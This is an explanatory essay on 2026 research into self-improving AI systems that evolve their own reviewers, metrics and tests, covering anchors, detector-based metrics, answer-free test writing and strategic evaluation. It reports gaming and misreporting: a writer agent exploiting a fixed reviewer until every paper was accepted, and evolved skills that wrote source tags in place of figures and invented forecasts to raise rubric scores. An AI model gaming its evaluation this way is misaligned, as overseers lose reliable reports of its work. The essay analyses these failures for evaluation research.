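A system that may replace its evaluator needs a way to tell whether the new one is better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an anchor for this, a fixed set of examples whose correct verdicts come from people or tests. It builds on the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the results, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them.

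In one experiment, a writer produces scientific papers and a reviewer accepts or rejects them. The anchor is a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which grades every writer during the epoch.
2. The search meanwhile creates rival reviewers and tests them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best record on the anchor takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
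4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases all the scores that depended on the old one, since two reviewers' scores aren't comparable. It rescores an old version only when the search returns to it.

To compare reviewers' records cautiously, the system scores each reviewer at the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), where s is the number of correct verdicts and f the number of wrong ones. A reviewer with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 64%, while one with 45 out of 50 scores about 80%.

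Iacob and colleagues prove that if every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, replacing the current evaluator with the one that has the highest estimate can lower true accuracy by at most 2η. This guarantee covers only examples like those in the anchor, so an evaluator that ignores something the anchor omits could remain in use forever.

Replacing reviewers seems to help against a familiar kind of proxy exploitation. When Iacob and colleagues kept one reviewer throughout, all 75 of the writer's validation papers were accepted by the end, but that reviewer agreed with the human decisions on only 78% of anchor papers. When they used their full method, which included replacing reviewers, the final reviewer agreed on 95%, though the margin of error was about 10 points.

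Four model reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer. The writer from a search with a fixed evaluator had an average acceptance rate of 21.8%. The Red Queen writer reached 38.8% at a similar search cost and 40.5% after a longer search. Without the reviewer that evolved in the same run, the rate still rose from about 26% to 44%. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewer saw any of the papers. The writer clearly got better at getting papers accepted by model reviewers, but it may or may not have written better science.

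### Who found the reviewers' bias

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The anchor couldn't reveal this, because it contained only human-written papers. A reviewer could judge all of those correctly and still accept too many AI-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues therefore gave new reviewers an extra reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of papers by the evolved writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%. The similar acceptance rates don't prove the reviewer is fair, because nobody established how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance.

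The system did some useful work by turning a one-line instruction into its own standard for acceptance, which requires a clear contribution and sound methods. But people noticed that the anchor left out AI-written papers and decided how to correct for it.

The results for mathematical proofs may show another bias, in which a grader favours the prover that evolved with it. Three graders marked 20 proofs from each of several provers. All three gave full marks to 11 proofs by a human-designed prover and to 9 by the prover from the fixed-evaluator search. For the best prover that evolved with the Red Queen grader, that grader gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the other two gave them to 8 and 9.

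This pattern would appear if the grader and prover missed the same errors. It would also appear if the grader recognised correct proofs that the other graders miss, and the Red Queen grader did agree best with human grades on other proofs. Someone would have to grade these 20 proofs by hand to tell which explanation is right.

In programming, where real tests exist, the search also used a score from an evolved code reviewer. The resulting agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks on the benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 21 for the agent from the fixed-evaluator search. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

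### Metrics built from small detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with an anchor of only ten items. Their system, Double Ratchet, evolves a metric along with a collection of skills, which are written instructions that help an agent do its tasks. The metric grades the agent's practice attempts, and the failures guide the next round of skills.

The metric consists of small detectors that each check for one kind of fault, such as code that crashes or a claim without a source. It can combine them with rules such as "any of these" or "at least two of these". An output passes if the combination finds no fault. The researchers take a pass to mean that the output has no known fault, not that it is correct.

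To create new detectors, the system groups outputs that the metric wrongly passes or on which the detectors disagree. A language model then writes a detector for each recurring fault. The detector must fire on at least half of its group and stay silent on outputs known to be good. The system chooses among combinations by the score

S = A × Dʷ − λC,

where A is agreement with the labels on the ten anchor items, D is agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs, C is the size of the combination, and w and λ are small constants. A separate set of 40 to 48 tasks, which neither loop can read, measures the results.

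This design protects the metric from useless detectors, but it can also keep out a detector for a real omission. Suppose none of the ten anchor items for a sorting task contains a repeated number. A detector for lost repeats then can't raise A. It also adds to C, and it lowers D whenever it correctly flags an output that most detectors pass. If the system wrote the detector from unlabelled outputs alone, another rule would keep it out of the metric until it improved agreement on the anchor, which it could not do with these items.

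### What the recovered gains show

Zhang and colleagues compared Double Ratchet with the same skill loop driven by correct grades or, for report writing, by the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of that loop's gain on Python exercises, 110% on database queries and 88% on report writing. With three runs per task, the excess over 100% on the first two tasks is within the noise.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that these figures show the system can replace a missing evaluation. On database queries, the evolved metric agreed with the correct grades only 50% of the time, yet the agent still got the full gain. Without the rules that tie the metric to the anchor, the metric for reports became almost useless in all three runs. It passed 94–100% of practice attempts while its self-reported score was perfect. Agents trained with it still did as well as those trained with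 a working metric.

Zhang and colleagues explain that practice helps by itself and that error messages are useful even when the verdict is wrong. The gains are therefore weak evidence of the metric's quality. A flawed metric would do much more harm in a loop that used it to decide which versions to release.

The database experiment also shows how an evaluation can become less complete as an agent improves. At first, most failed queries didn't compile, and the evolved metric agreed with the correct grades 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then gave the agent a fuller description of the databases, which nearly doubled its starting score. The agent stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to detect. Its remaining faulty queries ran without errors but returned the wrong values, and the metric's agreement with the correct grades fell to 50%.

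### An outside judge that was also wrong

In report writing, the agent had to put a tag beside each figure to identify its source, and the rubric counted the tags. Some evolved skills led the agent to write the tag instead of the figure. The rubric score rose by 0.26, even though at worst about 30% of tags had no figure beside them and some reports contained invented forecasts.

Neither loop detected this. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model outside both loops, compared the new reports with reports from before the skills evolved and preferred the old ones in 88% of the pairs it decided. Zhang and colleagues then added a detector for tags without values and rewrote the feedback to the agent. The share of such tags fell to about 1%, but Opus's preference for the old reports hardly changed.

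The judge turned out to dislike the tags themselves, which the task required. After the researchers explained the format to it, it judged the same reports very differently:

| Share of pairs in which the judge preferred the new report | General instructions | Format explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the judge's original objection was therefore mistaken, but it did lead the researchers to a real fault. An outside judge can also lack part of the target, and here people had to supply that part. The researchers conclude that evolution widens what a metric covers but can't create the ground truth.

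### Tests written without any answers

Veritas, a system described by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), writes a test without seeing a correct solution or any attempt at the task. It gets a task description and the starting files, and must produce a program that judges later attempts.

Such tests are often too strict. On 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, Veritas's tests accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions. Tests written by seven general-purpose harnesses with the same language model accepted fewer reference solutions, between 30% and 42%, partly because the harnesses more often failed to produce a working test. One common mistake is to guess the exact answer and reject everything else.

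Strict tests don't necessarily make a loop safe. Suppose one in ten proposed changes is correct, and the tests accept 45% of correct changes and 11% of faulty ones. Out of 100 proposals, the loop would accept about 4.5 correct changes and 9.9 faulty ones, so about two-thirds of the changes it accepted would be faulty.

The tests that come with benchmarks tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty solutions. Zhang and colleagues checked them by running deliberately faulty solutions. One test gave full marks to a data-processing program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of 146 tasks. On 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the tests gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers removed a block of its changes. Iacob and colleagues used these same tests as ground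 truth, so their standard for correctness had omissions as well.

The contrast is partly a result of the method. The researchers excluded tasks whose official tests rejected the reference solution, because they attributed such failures to their own setup. As a result, only the generated tests could reject a reference solution in the direct comparison. The contrast is still plausible, because people who write a benchmark usually run its tests on a correct solution and fix the tests until it passes, but they may never try most of the possible wrong solutions.

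Much of what Veritas adds also comes from outside, including a library of 19,603 rules taken from existing benchmarks, which it can search for unstated requirements. In one airline task, a customer asked to use all her free baggage allowance. Claude Code, working without the library and Veritas's other instructions, wrote a test that rejected a correct booking with one free bag. When given both, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership status and wrote a test that accepted the booking. On τ²-bench, removing the library lowered agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

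The agents recognised some omissions. In an earlier version of Veritas, they were asked to state which requirements they couldn't check with the available evidence. They often noticed, for example, that a promise made in conversation leaves no trace in a database. But enforcing these statements didn't improve agreement with the official verdicts enough, so the loop improving Veritas discarded the change. After the loop ended, the researchers added an instruction to mark such requirements as unchecked instead of inventing a test for them. They haven't yet used Veritas's tests inside another improvement loop.

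### Adding what outsiders report

An anchor can grow when somebody discovers a gap in it. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer, who each know only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter, while the developer wants a high score.

If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to care about any others. Truong and colleagues prove that in this case there may always be an unlisted task important enough to make a different model the better choice.

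Choosing tasks at random and keeping them secret can help, because the developer then prepares for every task it thinks might come up. Let μ describe how much each task matters, and π how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. With one random task, the loss to society is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task.

Keeping the tests secret works through the developer's beliefs, so it helps with an omission only if the developer already knows about it. A developer who suspects that someone will test repeated numbers has a reason to handle them, even if the evaluator has never thought of them. A loop that simply keeps the highest-scoring candidates responds only to their scores, so secret tests wouldn't make it handle repeats if the tests omit them.

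Secrecy also wears off as the developer sees which tasks appear. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round and N tasks matter in all, the bound on the loss after t rounds is

4B × kt/(kt + N).

With 1,000 tasks in all and 10 revealed per round, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and half after 100.

The evaluator can counter this by correcting its own choice of tasks. In each round of the model, it finds a task it tests too rarely and moves a share ρ of the evaluation towards that task and similar ones. The part of the bound that comes from the original bias is multiplied by (1 − ρ) each round. With ρ = 0.1, about 10% of that part remains after 22 rounds, plus an error from the corrections themselves.

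Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 400 questions that drew on eight skills. The evaluator started with questions on only four of the skills. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds without correction, but with correction it rose at first and then fell.

However, the model assumes that the evaluator discovers the gaps in its tests and finds the largest ones most often. Truong and colleagues suggest that regular audits and users' reports of failures could make this happen. For the sorting function, someone would add a test after the teacher complains about the missing exam mark. Truong and colleagues also warn that evaluators can be slow to add tasks even when plenty are available. HELM, a well-known public leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.
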